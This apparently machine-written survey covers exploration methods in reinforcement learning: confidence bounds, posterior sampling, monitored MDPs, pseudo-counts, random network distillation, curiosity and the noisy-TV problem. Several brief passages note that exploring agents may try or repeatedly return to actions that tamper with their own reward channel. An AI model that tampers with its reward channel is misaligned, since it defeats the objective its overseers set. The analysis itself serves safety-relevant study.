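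As with R-max, the constants are too large for the guarantee to predict performance. The chain that needs ten correct actions has 11 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed limit on regret exceeds the number of steps taken, and is therefore uninformative, until about 650 million steps.

### UCBVI: a bonus on the value alone

UCRL2's regret bound grows in proportion to S, whereas the lower bound grows with √S. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) closed this gap for episodic tasks, in which the agent returns to a starting state every H steps. For each state-action pair, UCRL2 must allow for errors in S separate probabilities. But the agent needs only the expected value of the next state, so Azar and colleagues put a confidence bound on that instead.

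Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), works backwards from the last step of the episode. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as ordinary value iteration on the observed frequencies, with the bonus added to the reward. The agent caps each value at H, the largest possible return when rewards are at most 1, and then acts greedily for one episode. In the simpler version, the bonus after n trials is 7HL/√n, where L = log(5SAT/δ). This version's regret is on the order of H·√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

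A second version replaces H in the main part of the bonus with the spread of the estimated values of the next states. If an action always leads to equally good states, its bonus shrinks much faster. The total spread over an episode is limited because large swings in value cannot happen at every step. This reduces the regret to the order of √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for long enough runs. Ignoring constants, the chain with ten correct actions would need about 2.7 million steps.

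### Q-learning with a confidence bonus

Q-learning can use the same idea without a model. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, every Q-value starts at H. After the t-th visit to a state-action pair at a given step of the episode, the agent adds a bonus of c·√(H³ι/t) to the update, where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The update also includes the value of the next state, which contains that state's own bonuses. Optimism about a distant action therefore moves back towards the start one step per visit, whereas UCBVI carries it all the way back in one round of planning.

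The algorithm also uses a learning rate of (H + 1)/(H + t) instead of 1/t. With H = 10, the hundredth result gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the estimate depends less on early updates, which were made when the values of later states were still inaccurate. The proof depends on this rate to avoid regret that grows exponentially with H.

The table compares the episodic methods when transition probabilities may differ between steps of an episode. Allowing this difference multiplies UCBVI's regret by √H. All entries omit constants and logarithmic factors and apply to long runs.

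| Method | Regret after T steps | Multiple of the lower bound if H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy, table starting at zero | at least the smaller of T and A^(H/2) | grows with T until T reaches A^50 |
| Q-learning, simple bonus | √(H⁴SAT) | 100 |
| Q-learning, variance-based bonus | √(H³SAT) | 10 |
| UCBVI, simple bonus | √(H³SAT) | 10 |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus | √(H²SAT) | 1 |
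| Lower bound for any algorithm | √(H²SAT) | 1 |

Q-learning also needs much less memory than the model-based methods. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an algorithm that needs about as little memory but removes the remaining factor of √H, so its regret is on the order of √(H²SAT).

### The strongest bounds so far

Two gaps remained between these results and the lower bound. The first was that algorithms needed many episodes before their guarantees became optimal. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) closed this gap with an algorithm whose guarantee is optimal for any number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

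The second gap was the logarithmic factors. Zamir, Boone and colleagues removed them for sufficiently long runs in *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), with an expected regret on the order of √(H³SAK) over K episodes, or equivalently √(H²SAT), since T = HK. Standard bonuses contain a logarithm that stays fixed throughout the run, so they are larger than necessary for state-action pairs the agent has tried often. Zamir and colleagues divide by the number of visits inside the logarithm, so it shrinks as data accumulate.

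The algorithm with the best known guarantee for long runs uses this smaller bonus. Its estimates can fall below the true value, so the agent is no longer reliably optimistic. The proof instead bounds how far below they can fall and how much these errors affect earlier steps.

However, the method is far from practical. One term in its bonus is 4,096 · H²SL/n, where L is another logarithmic factor. On the ten-step chain with a billion episodes, this term alone exceeds the highest possible return until a pair has about 42 million visits. Zamir and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants and expect that others could improve them greatly.

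### Posterior sampling

An agent can also explore without adding a bonus. In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and updates it as data arrive. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random from the updated distribution and follows the best policy for that environment. Sometimes it draws an environment in which a little-known action is excellent, so it tries that action. Because it keeps the same draw for the whole episode, it can carry out a long plan.

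In a two-armed bandit, each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, and all values of each arm's true mean are equally likely at the outset. Arm A has given 1 on 60 of 100 pulls and arm B on 2 of 5. A posterior-sampling agent has about a 19 percent chance of pulling B next. UCB1 is certain to pull it, and epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 has a 5 percent chance. If B had instead given 1 on 40 of 100 pulls, the chance would fall to about 0.2 percent under posterior sampling but stay at 5 percent under epsilon-greedy.

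Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that unmodified posterior sampling has regret on the order of √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, for any prior. Earlier proofs of comparably sharp bounds required restrictions on the prior, such as independence between different parts of the environment. The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled environment and the true one have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable return is the same in both on average. The expected regret therefore equals the average amount by which the policy's return in the sampled environment exceeds its return in the true one, and this difference shrinks as the agent learns.

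This is a bound on Bayesian regret, which averages over environments drawn from the prior. UCBVI's guarantee holds for each environment separately and needs no prior, so confidence bounds have the stronger theoretical case when the designer cannot say which environments are likely. In practice, posterior sampling often does better. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) note in *Beyond Optimism* that it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than UCRL methods, although this depends strongly on the prior.

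Computing the updated distribution exactly can be intractable even for small tasks, so practical versions approximate it, for instance with a set of randomised value estimates. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) describes RandQL (2023), which randomises the learning rates, as the first tractable version that needs no model.

### What a confidence-bound agent neglects

All these methods direct the agent to actions that might still be the best. Once the data show that an action is poor, the agent rarely tries it again. Suppose again that A and B have true means of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the observed averages match them. UCB1 pulls B about 310 times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 350 more times in the next 990,000. It tries B about once every 120 rounds near round 10,000, and about once every 16,000 rounds near round one million.

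UCB1 never abandons an arm, because ln t keeps growing. With a bonus that depends only on n, as in MBIE-EB, the agent can stop trying an arm for good. If the bonus is 1.5/√n, B's optimistic value falls below A's true mean of 0.6 after 57 trials. The agent then never tries B again, as long as A's optimistic value stays above that mean. In an MDP, the agent also stops exploring any states it can reach only through the abandoned action.

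Unlike UCB1, epsilon-greedy keeps trying poor actions at a fixed rate. With ε = 0.1, it pulls B about 50,000 times in a million rounds. Suppose one pull of B in 10,000 has an unusual result, such as giving the agent access to its reward channel. Epsilon-greedy would almost certainly encounter that result within the million rounds, whereas UCB1 would have about a 6 percent chance. Directed exploration finds long sequences of untried actions much faster, but it can be slower to find a rare result of an action that usually gives low reward.

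### When the agent cannot see its reward

Optimism works because a trial either confirms a high estimate or lowers it. Parisi and colleagues give an example in which a trial can do neither. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin in the leftmost cell and a large coin in the rightmost. The agent receives the reward for any coin it collects, but can observe that reward only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing it carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button.

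An optimistic agent starts with equally high estimates for both coins. It goes to the left coin because that is closer, but does not observe its reward, so the estimate stays high and the agent goes there again. It has no reason to press the button, because pressing it lowers the agent's reward by a known amount and neither coin's estimate could rise further. Posterior sampling has a similar weakness. If pressing the button is never part of the best policy in the environments that the agent samples, the agent never gets the information that would distinguish those environments.

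Parisi and colleagues use the monitored MDP, which adds a second process, the monitor, between the environment and the agent. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or only a signal that the reward is unobservable. The agent still aims to maximise the total reward, including the part it can't see. The monitor is a simple model of a reward channel that responds to the agent's actions. However, the convergence results assume that the monitor never changes the environment's reward, so they don't cover reward tampering.

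Their remedy separates exploration from estimates of reward. At each step, the agent finds the state-action pair with the fewest visits and divides the logarithm of the number of steps so far by that pair's visit count. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a threshold of 1, for example, an agent that has taken a million steps still explores if any pair has fewer than 14 visits.

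To learn how to reach each pair, the agent trains a separate value function with an artificial reward of 1 for visiting that pair and 0 otherwise. The agent can always observe this reward, whatever the monitor does. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method visits every pair infinitely often and behaves greedily in the limit, provided that the expected time to reach any pair from any state is bounded. The number of value functions grows with the number of pairs, and the method so far applies only to environments small enough to list every pair.

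They tested it on small gridworlds with a large coin worth 1, distracting coins worth 0.1, and monitors of increasing difficulty, running each method 100 times. When rewards were always visible and moves had fixed results, a greedy agent with optimistic starting values did as well as possible. When the monitor randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time, that agent often settled on a worse policy. Epsilon-greedy exploration, with or without a bonus for rarely visited pairs, also failed in most runs on the harder monitors. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor.

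A confidence-bound agent gives up on an action once the action's optimistic value is too low, but an agent with the remedy returns to every state-action pair, however little reward it gives. It would therefore keep trying actions that affect the reward channel, even if they had so far only reduced its reward.

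## Bonuses for large environments: pseudo-counts, random networks and prediction error

R-max, UCB1 and similar methods keep a separate record for each state or action, so they work only if the agent returns to the same states many times. An agent that sees its environment through a camera or on a video-game screen hardly ever sees the same image twice. Researchers have therefore replaced the visit count with other measures of how familiar a situation is. Most of these measures use neural networks, which are functions with many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A trained network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it can treat a new image as familiar if it resembles earlier ones.

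### Why visit counts stop working

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose state and action together consist of 26 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into only ten intervals would produce a table of visit counts with 10^26 entries. At a million steps per second, the robot could fill at most about one in three trillion entries in a year.

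In a large environment, nearly every state the agent meets has a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that such a count can't show how novel a state is. A screen on which one car has moved by a pixel gets the same bonus as a room the agent has never entered, so the bonus doesn't guide exploration.

The substitutes for counts mostly follow one scheme, which *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) writes as

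r = e + β · i

Here e is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task, and i is the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. The constant β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. The agent learns from r with a standard algorithm. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts intrinsic rewards for exploration into those based on prediction errors and those based on the diversity of the agent's data, such as counts.

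In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) note that with neural networks, the effect of a bonus spreads only as fast as the agent collects experience and trains on it, whereas MBIE-EB spreads it to distant states immediately.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues start from a density model, which takes an observation and returns a probability for it, based on everything the agent has observed so far. The agent notes the probability ρ of its current observation, trains the model on that observation once, and notes the new probability ρ′. If the two probabilities came from an ordinary tally, with N̂ sightings of this observation among n̂ in total, they would be

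ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The agent knows ρ and ρ′, so it can solve for the other two numbers. The first equation gives N̂ = ρ · n̂. Putting this into the second gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N̂ = ρ · (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

This number is the pseudo-count. Suppose a screen has a probability of 0.02 and one more sighting raises it to 0.03. Then n̂ is 97 and N̂ is 1.94, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice. If one more sighting of another screen raises its probability only from 0.02 to 0.0201, its pseudo-count is about 196. The two screens start with the same probability, so only the size of the change distinguishes them.

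In their experiments with Atari video games, Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01). This gives 0.036 for the first screen, 0.0036 for the second, and 0.5 for a screen with a pseudo-count of zero.

When the density model simply counts observations, the formula recovers the true count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works through a model with four possible observations that starts with a count of one for each. If N of the first t observations are of a given kind, then ρ is (N + 1)/(t + 4) and ρ′ is (N + 2)/(t + 5), so the pseudo-count is N + 1. With a bonus of 1/√N̂, the total bonus grows without limit, but the average per step tends to zero whatever the agent does. An agent that divides 10,000 steps evenly among the four observations collects a total bonus of about 394, or about 0.04 per step, compared with a total of 199 if it sees only one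 of them.

A better density model also generalises. Bellemare and colleagues tested theirs on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They made the agent wait for 250,000 frames, walk up the screen for the next 250,000, and repeat the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars' positions made the screen slightly different each time.

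The absolute numbers were less accurate. By the end, the agent had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, and the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures. The ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong. The designer can change β to correct for counts that are all too low by the same factor, but not for a wrong ratio.

The density model must never assign an observation a lower probability after one more sighting, or the pseudo-count becomes negative. It must also learn more slowly as data accumulate. Otherwise, each sighting keeps changing the probability as much as the first few did, and the observation never looks familiar. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) examines these requirements for PixelCNN, a neural network that models images more accurately than the simple model Bellemare and colleagues used.

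The best-known test of these methods is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps and rewards are far apart. The first level has 24 rooms, and most earlier agents had average scores close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to travel through 15 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 by 100 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues also tried optimistic starting values on five hard games, but they helped only in *Freeway*. In a test on 60 games with another learning algorithm, the agent did little or no better than random play in 10 games with the bonus, compared with 15 without it.

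### Counting by hashing

Tang and colleagues kept real counts but merged similar states before counting. A hash function maps each state to a short code, and the agent counts how often each code has occurred. The bonus for a state is β / √n, where n is the count for its code.

Their simplest hash function, SimHash, chooses k random directions in advance. For each direction, it multiplies the numbers that describe the state by the numbers that describe the direction, adds up the products and keeps only the sign. For example, with the directions (1, −1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.3, 1), the state (2, 1) gives the sums 1, −1.5 and 1.6, so its code is + − +. The nearby state (2.2, 0.9) has the same code, while (−1, 2) has the code − + +. The agent therefore counts the first two states together and the third separately. Fewer states share a code as k grows, and if k is too large, almost every state counts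 as new again. If k is too small, the agent can't tell an unexplored region from a familiar one.

SimHash compares only the directions of states, so (4, 2) has the same code as (2, 1). Raw pixels are also a poor guide to how similar two situations in a game are. Tang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of processing the screen before hashing it. One divides it into square cells and records the rough average colour of each. The other uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code from which it can reconstruct the image.

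Tang and colleagues added the bonus to a standard learning algorithm and tested it on four simulated control tasks with rare rewards. The algorithm failed completely when it explored only through random noise, but with the bonus it reached the goal in all four. On six Atari games, the results depended on the hash function. Hashing raw pixels raised the average score in *Frostbite* from 2,869 to 4,683 but left it at zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game, the average was 75 when hashing with the autoencoder and 238 with the colour cells. The pseudo-count agent averaged 3,439, but it used a learning algorithm that could train repeatedly on old experience. Tang and colleagues think this helped it learn from very rare rewards.

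### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measures novelty without counting. Its method, RND, uses two neural networks that each take the current observation and return a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

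Suppose the target returns (0.3, −0.8) for a new screen and the predictor returns (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. After the agent has seen many similar screens, the predictor might return (0.29, −0.78), and the bonus falls to 0.0005. The target's outputs are arbitrary and serve only to give the predictor a task that it can do well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones.

A powerful enough predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on all inputs, and new screens would then earn no bonus. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured its error on unseen images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training images of that digit grew, so the predictor didn't learn to copy the target on all inputs at once.

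"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons for a large prediction error: too little data, randomness in the quantity to predict, a model that can't represent the answer, and a training process that fails to find it. Only the first indicates novelty. RND removes the second and third because the target's output is a fixed function of the observation and the predictor can have the same structure as the target. Removing randomness matters because a bonus for failing to predict random events can keep an agent watching them forever.

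The agent also estimates its future extrinsic and intrinsic rewards separately. Burda and colleagues stop the extrinsic total when the game ends but let the intrinsic total continue into the next game. If the intrinsic total stopped too, an agent about to attempt a difficult jump would treat failure as losing everything it might ever discover, when it would only need time to get back to the same point.

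Most runs used about two billion frames. Without any reward from the game, the agent consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. When it also received the game's rewards, its average score was 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. In *Venture*, it scored 1,859, while the same learning algorithm without a bonus scored zero. In *Private Eye*, the bonus raised the score from 105 to 8,666, still far below the human average of 69,571. The bonus made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and no version found any positive reward in *Pitfall!*.

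Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not choices that must be coordinated over a long period. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors and forgo the immediate reward for opening nearer ones. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward, so the agent rarely finished the level.

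*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two further weaknesses. The bonus depends on how the designer sets the target's random weights, and it fades as the predictor learns to generalise, which can happen before the agent has finished exploring.

### More accurate count estimates

The RND bonus falls as the agent gains experience, but it doesn't correspond to a number of visits. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) summarises a method that Lobel and colleagues found in 2023 for getting an actual count from prediction errors. Whenever the agent visits a state, it draws a random number with an average of zero and a variance of one, for instance by flipping a coin worth +1 or −1. A network then learns to predict the result from the state. The state contains no information about the result, so the best the network can do is predict the average of the results so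 far for that state.

That average shrinks at a known rate. After one visit it is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After four visits its square has a 1/8 chance of being 1, a 1/2 chance of being 1/4, and is otherwise 0, so the expected square is 1/4. After n visits the expected square is 1/n. The agent can estimate 1/n by flipping many coins at each visit and averaging the squared predictions. The square root of this estimate is the bonus that MBIE-EB uses. Because a network makes the predictions, similar states also share some of their counts.

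*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) applies a similar idea to RND. It replaces the target network's fixed output with a random draw from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to work out how the bonus will shrink. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold in practice, because a network produces the distributions and may give similar states similar ones.

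*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on hashing by using a network to learn the codes. Earlier methods divided the state-action space into a grid, which produces an enormous number of cells and often separates neighbouring points. The new method represents each state-action pair by a sequence of learned codes and counts how often each sequence occurs. Its agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't test unfamiliar actions, so it avoids actions with low counts instead of seeking them out. *Count Counts* (2025) applies count-based bonuses to language models.

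### Curiosity as prediction error

Another approach uses prediction error as the intrinsic reward. The agent trains a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed an early version of this. As the model improves, familiar parts of the environment stop producing intrinsic reward, so the agent does better by going elsewhere.

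Prediction error can also stay high because the event is random. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore rewarded the agent for an expected improvement in the reliability of its predictions. The system chose actions with Q-learning and, in a test environment with random outcomes, could do better than earlier systems that trained their models through random search. Later researchers found improvement hard to measure efficiently in large environments, and many went back to rewarding the error itself.

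*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) kept prediction error as the bonus but changed what the agent has to predict. An agent that predicts every pixel will keep getting a bonus for watching leaves move in the wind, because it can't predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues argue that the agent should predict only things that it can control or that can affect it, which excludes the leaves.

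Their intrinsic curiosity module has three parts. An encoder turns each screen into a list of 288 numbers, its features. An inverse model takes the features of two consecutive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training the inverse model also trains the encoder. If the agent turned left, the walls on the screen moved right, so the features must include the position of the walls. The leaves don't help predict the action, so training does not push the encoder to represent them.

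The third part, a forward model, predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The bonus is proportional to the squared error of this prediction. The filter doesn't remove randomness that the agent's own actions cause.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the shooting game *Doom*, with a single reward for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it found it every time with the module and never without it. From 350 steps, it succeeded in about two-thirds of runs with the module, while a version that predicted pixels always failed. Each comparison used only three runs. When white noise covered 40 percent of the screen, the agent with the module still succeeded every time from 270 steps, but the version that predicted pixels did much worse.

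In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent whose only reward was a curiosity bonus crossed more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dying early limited how much of the game the agent could see, so its bonus ran out unless it learned to survive.

### Information gain and disagreement

Prediction error is an indirect sign that the agent has something to learn. Houthooft and colleagues measure learning directly. Their forward model has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, so it represents both what the agent believes about its environment and how certain it is. After each step, the agent updates these distributions. The bonus is the information gain, which measures how far the new distributions have moved from the old ones. (The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the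 two distributions are the same.)

Suppose the distribution for one weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A surprising step changes these to 0.5 and 0.8, which gives an information gain of 0.17. A later step changes them only to 0.51 and 0.79, for a gain of 0.0002. The agent gets no bonus for an event that leaves its beliefs unchanged, however large the prediction error. Computing the exact distributions is usually intractable, so the method, VIME, approximates them by treating the weights as independent and normally distributed.

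On control tasks with rare rewards, VIME did much better than random noise, which almost never reached the goal. In the *Doom* maze, with the agent starting 270 steps from the vest, VIME raised one learning algorithm's average score from 26 to 46 percent, according to figures that Pathak and colleagues quote. Their curiosity module reached 100 percent, but with a different algorithm.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a density model that combines several simpler ones, the information gain from an observation is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. When N̂ is 100, the gain is at most 0.01, while a bonus of 1/√N̂ is still 0.1. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus is at most a constant times 1/n. A bonus proportional to immediate information gain can therefore fade before the agent has enough data to find a nearly optimal policy.

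Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use a simpler way to estimate what the agent doesn't know. They train five forward models with different starting weights and different random samples of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of the five predictions. If the models predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for some feature of the next observation, the variance is 0.076. After more training they might predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, with a variance of 0.0002. When the outcome is random, all five models eventually predict its average, so the disagreement disappears even though each prediction is still wrong.

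An agent can also compute the disagreement bonus for an action before taking it, because disagreement depends only on the current observation and the action, whereas prediction error requires the next observation. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust the policy directly towards actions with high disagreement, but only over short horizons. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies disagreement to autonomous driving, where the agent explores without a task reward to train a model of its environment.

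### Curiosity without a task

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with the error of a forward model as their only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, two-player *Pong* and two three-dimensional mazes. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent that only tries to stay alive can score well in many games. They recorded game scores only to evaluate the agents.

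The study compared four kinds of features for the forward model to predict. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well. Curious agents scored higher than a random agent in 70 percent of the Atari games with these random features, and in 75 percent with features from an inverse model. Inverse-model features also transferred better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* In that game, a curious agent with enough parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

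The researchers suggest that curious agents often score well because game designers reward players for reaching new places. In *Breakout*, the player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, and each missing brick makes the pattern on the screen less familiar. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent can easily predict, so a curious agent tries to keep playing. When curious agents played both sides of *Pong*, the rallies became so long that the software running the game malfunctioned and the screen began to change colour at random.

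Doing better than random play is a low standard, however, and in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than that. The explanation also gives no reason to expect curiosity and reward to coincide in environments that were not designed to guide a player.

One of the mazes had nine rooms and a reward only in the last. An agent that received just this reward never found it, while an agent with an added curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

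### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

The published scores give a rough history of these methods but are not a controlled comparison, because the learning algorithms differed and the RND experiments used about ten times as many frames as the hashing experiments.

| Method | Year | Average score | Best run reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing, with colour cells | 2016 | 238 | not given |
| Pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,439 | 6,600 |
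| No bonus, in the RND experiments | 2018 | 2,497 | not given |
| Forward-model error, in the RND experiments | 2018 | 400 | not given |
| RND | 2018 | 8,152 | 17,500 |
| Average human player | – | 4,753 | – |

By 2018, an agent with no bonus could score about 2,500, so some of the progress since 2016 came from better algorithms and more experience. The comparison between RND and forward-model error is fairer, because the two agents differed only in what they had to predict. The best RND run came from a separate experiment, in which the agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once.

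In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues reported a much higher average score, more than 43,000, for Go-Explore. The algorithm stores the states it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there with random actions. Its exploration is still directed because it favours returning to states it has seldom visited.

### Optimism before the first visit

R-max gives an action the highest possible value before the agent has taken it. A learned intrinsic reward can't do this, because the agent receives it only after taking the action. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call the missing property first-visit optimism.

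Suppose an agent enters a new state with two actions, left and right, that both start with a value of zero. It happens to go left and receives a bonus of 0.1. The value of left rises and the value of right stays at zero, so a greedy agent goes left again. If the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, it is still 0.01 after 100 visits, and left still has the higher value. R-max with m = 1 would go right on its second visit to the state.

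An agent with a learned bonus therefore takes many actions, including any that alter the reward channel, for the first time by chance or because its network happens to give them a high value. The bonus can bring the agent back to the state where such an action is available, but it doesn't favour the action until the agent has tried it.

How much this matters depends on how random the policy is and how many untried actions the agent must take in a row. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent needs undirected exploration to reach unseen states. They also tried counting state-action pairs instead of states and found no significant improvement, possibly because the policy was already random enough to try most actions in a new state. Random actions are much less likely to produce a long sequence of correct moves. The curious agent in *Super Mario Bros.* got stuck at a pit 38 percent of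 the way through the first level, because jumping across requires a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent never saw the other side, so it couldn't earn a bonus for anything there.

Wahab and colleagues add the bonus to the agent's value estimates instead of its rewards. Their method, VBE, creates several random functions that each assign a number to every state-action pair. For each function, a network learns to predict those numbers. A pair's value bonus is the largest prediction error among these networks, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum of estimated value and scaled bonus. Before training, the predictions are wrong for every action, so untried actions have a bonus from the start.

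If the networks simply copied the random functions, the error for a familiar action would soon vanish even if the action led somewhere unexplored. VBE avoids this by treating each random function f as a set of Q-values and working out which rewards would produce them. When the agent moves from the pair (s, a) to the pair (s′, a′), the artificial reward is

f(s, a) − γ · f(s′, a′)

For example, let f be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for three successive pairs, after which the episode ends, and let γ be 0.9. The rewards are 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, then 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23, then 0.3. Their discounted total is 0.35 + 0.9 · 0.23 + 0.81 · 0.3 = 0.8, the value of f for the first pair. The networks learn from these rewards much as Q-learning does, so each update includes the network's own estimate for the next pair. An error in an unexplored state therefore spreads back to the estimates for the actions that lead there.

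Wahab and colleagues tested how much of an environment agents explore without any reward. They used Deepsea, a grid of size N where reaching the far corner takes N correct actions in a row, like reaching the end of the chain. On a grid of size 50, with 1,275 reachable states, all the methods quickly found about 300. RND then made little progress, while VBE eventually visited every state, even with a single random function. A version of VBE whose networks simply copied the random functions explored more than RND but did not cover the grid.

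VBE also learned fastest and had the best final performance on four standard exploration tasks with rewards. Its advantage was much smaller on six Atari games, where Wahab and colleagues ran each method three times for 25 million steps. VBE and RND performed similarly in several games, RND was slightly better in *Pitfall!*, and no method did well in *Private Eye*. The value bonuses shrank to zero in all the experiments, but Wahab and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees this while the agent's policy is still changing.

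## The noisy-TV problem and other ways a bonus misleads

An exploration bonus should shrink as the agent learns about its environment, but a bonus for prediction error shrinks only if the predictions can improve. When an event is random, the agent can keep watching it and collecting the bonus without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a curious agent watching television static.

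### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent collects more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so more data does not remove it.

Suppose a screen has two pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). The first is always white, and a coin flip sets the second at every step. After n observations of a pixel, w of them white, the agent predicts a brightness of (w + 1)/(n + 2). At the start it predicts 0.5 for both pixels, with a squared error of 0.25 for each. After 98 observations it predicts 0.99 for the first pixel, with an error of 0.0001. It still predicts about 0.5 for the second, so the error is still about 0.25 however the coin lands.

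The agent has learned something about the second pixel too. If it began by treating every probability of white as equally likely, the variance of its belief about that probability has fallen from 0.083 to about 0.0025. This variance is the epistemic part of its uncertainty, but its fall is hard to see in the total error.

Some curious agents receive a bonus equal to the negative logarithm of the probability their model gave to what happened. Burda and colleagues point out that, even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the event, a measure of its randomness. A fair coin gives 1 bit per flip forever and a fair die about 2.6 bits per roll, so the agent prefers the die. The researchers add that an event also attracts the agent in this way if the model is too simple to predict it or the agent can't see its cause.

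In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues divide the expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the event, bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the data the agent might have collected, and variance is the part that depends on the data it happened to collect. They argue that a curious agent should look for high variance, which more data would reduce, but the agent observes only the total error.

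### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their experiments with games, so they built an environment to produce it. They added a television to a nine-room maze in which a curious agent usually learns to reach the reward in the last room, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned much more slowly, with both random features and inverse-model features. In long enough runs, some still learned to reach the reward consistently.

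The channel button makes the problem harder to solve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise already present in the environment from noise the agent switches on. An inverse model can filter out moving leaves, which the agent doesn't control. But if a picture changes whenever the agent presses a button, the change shows that the agent pressed it, so training pushes the features to include the picture.

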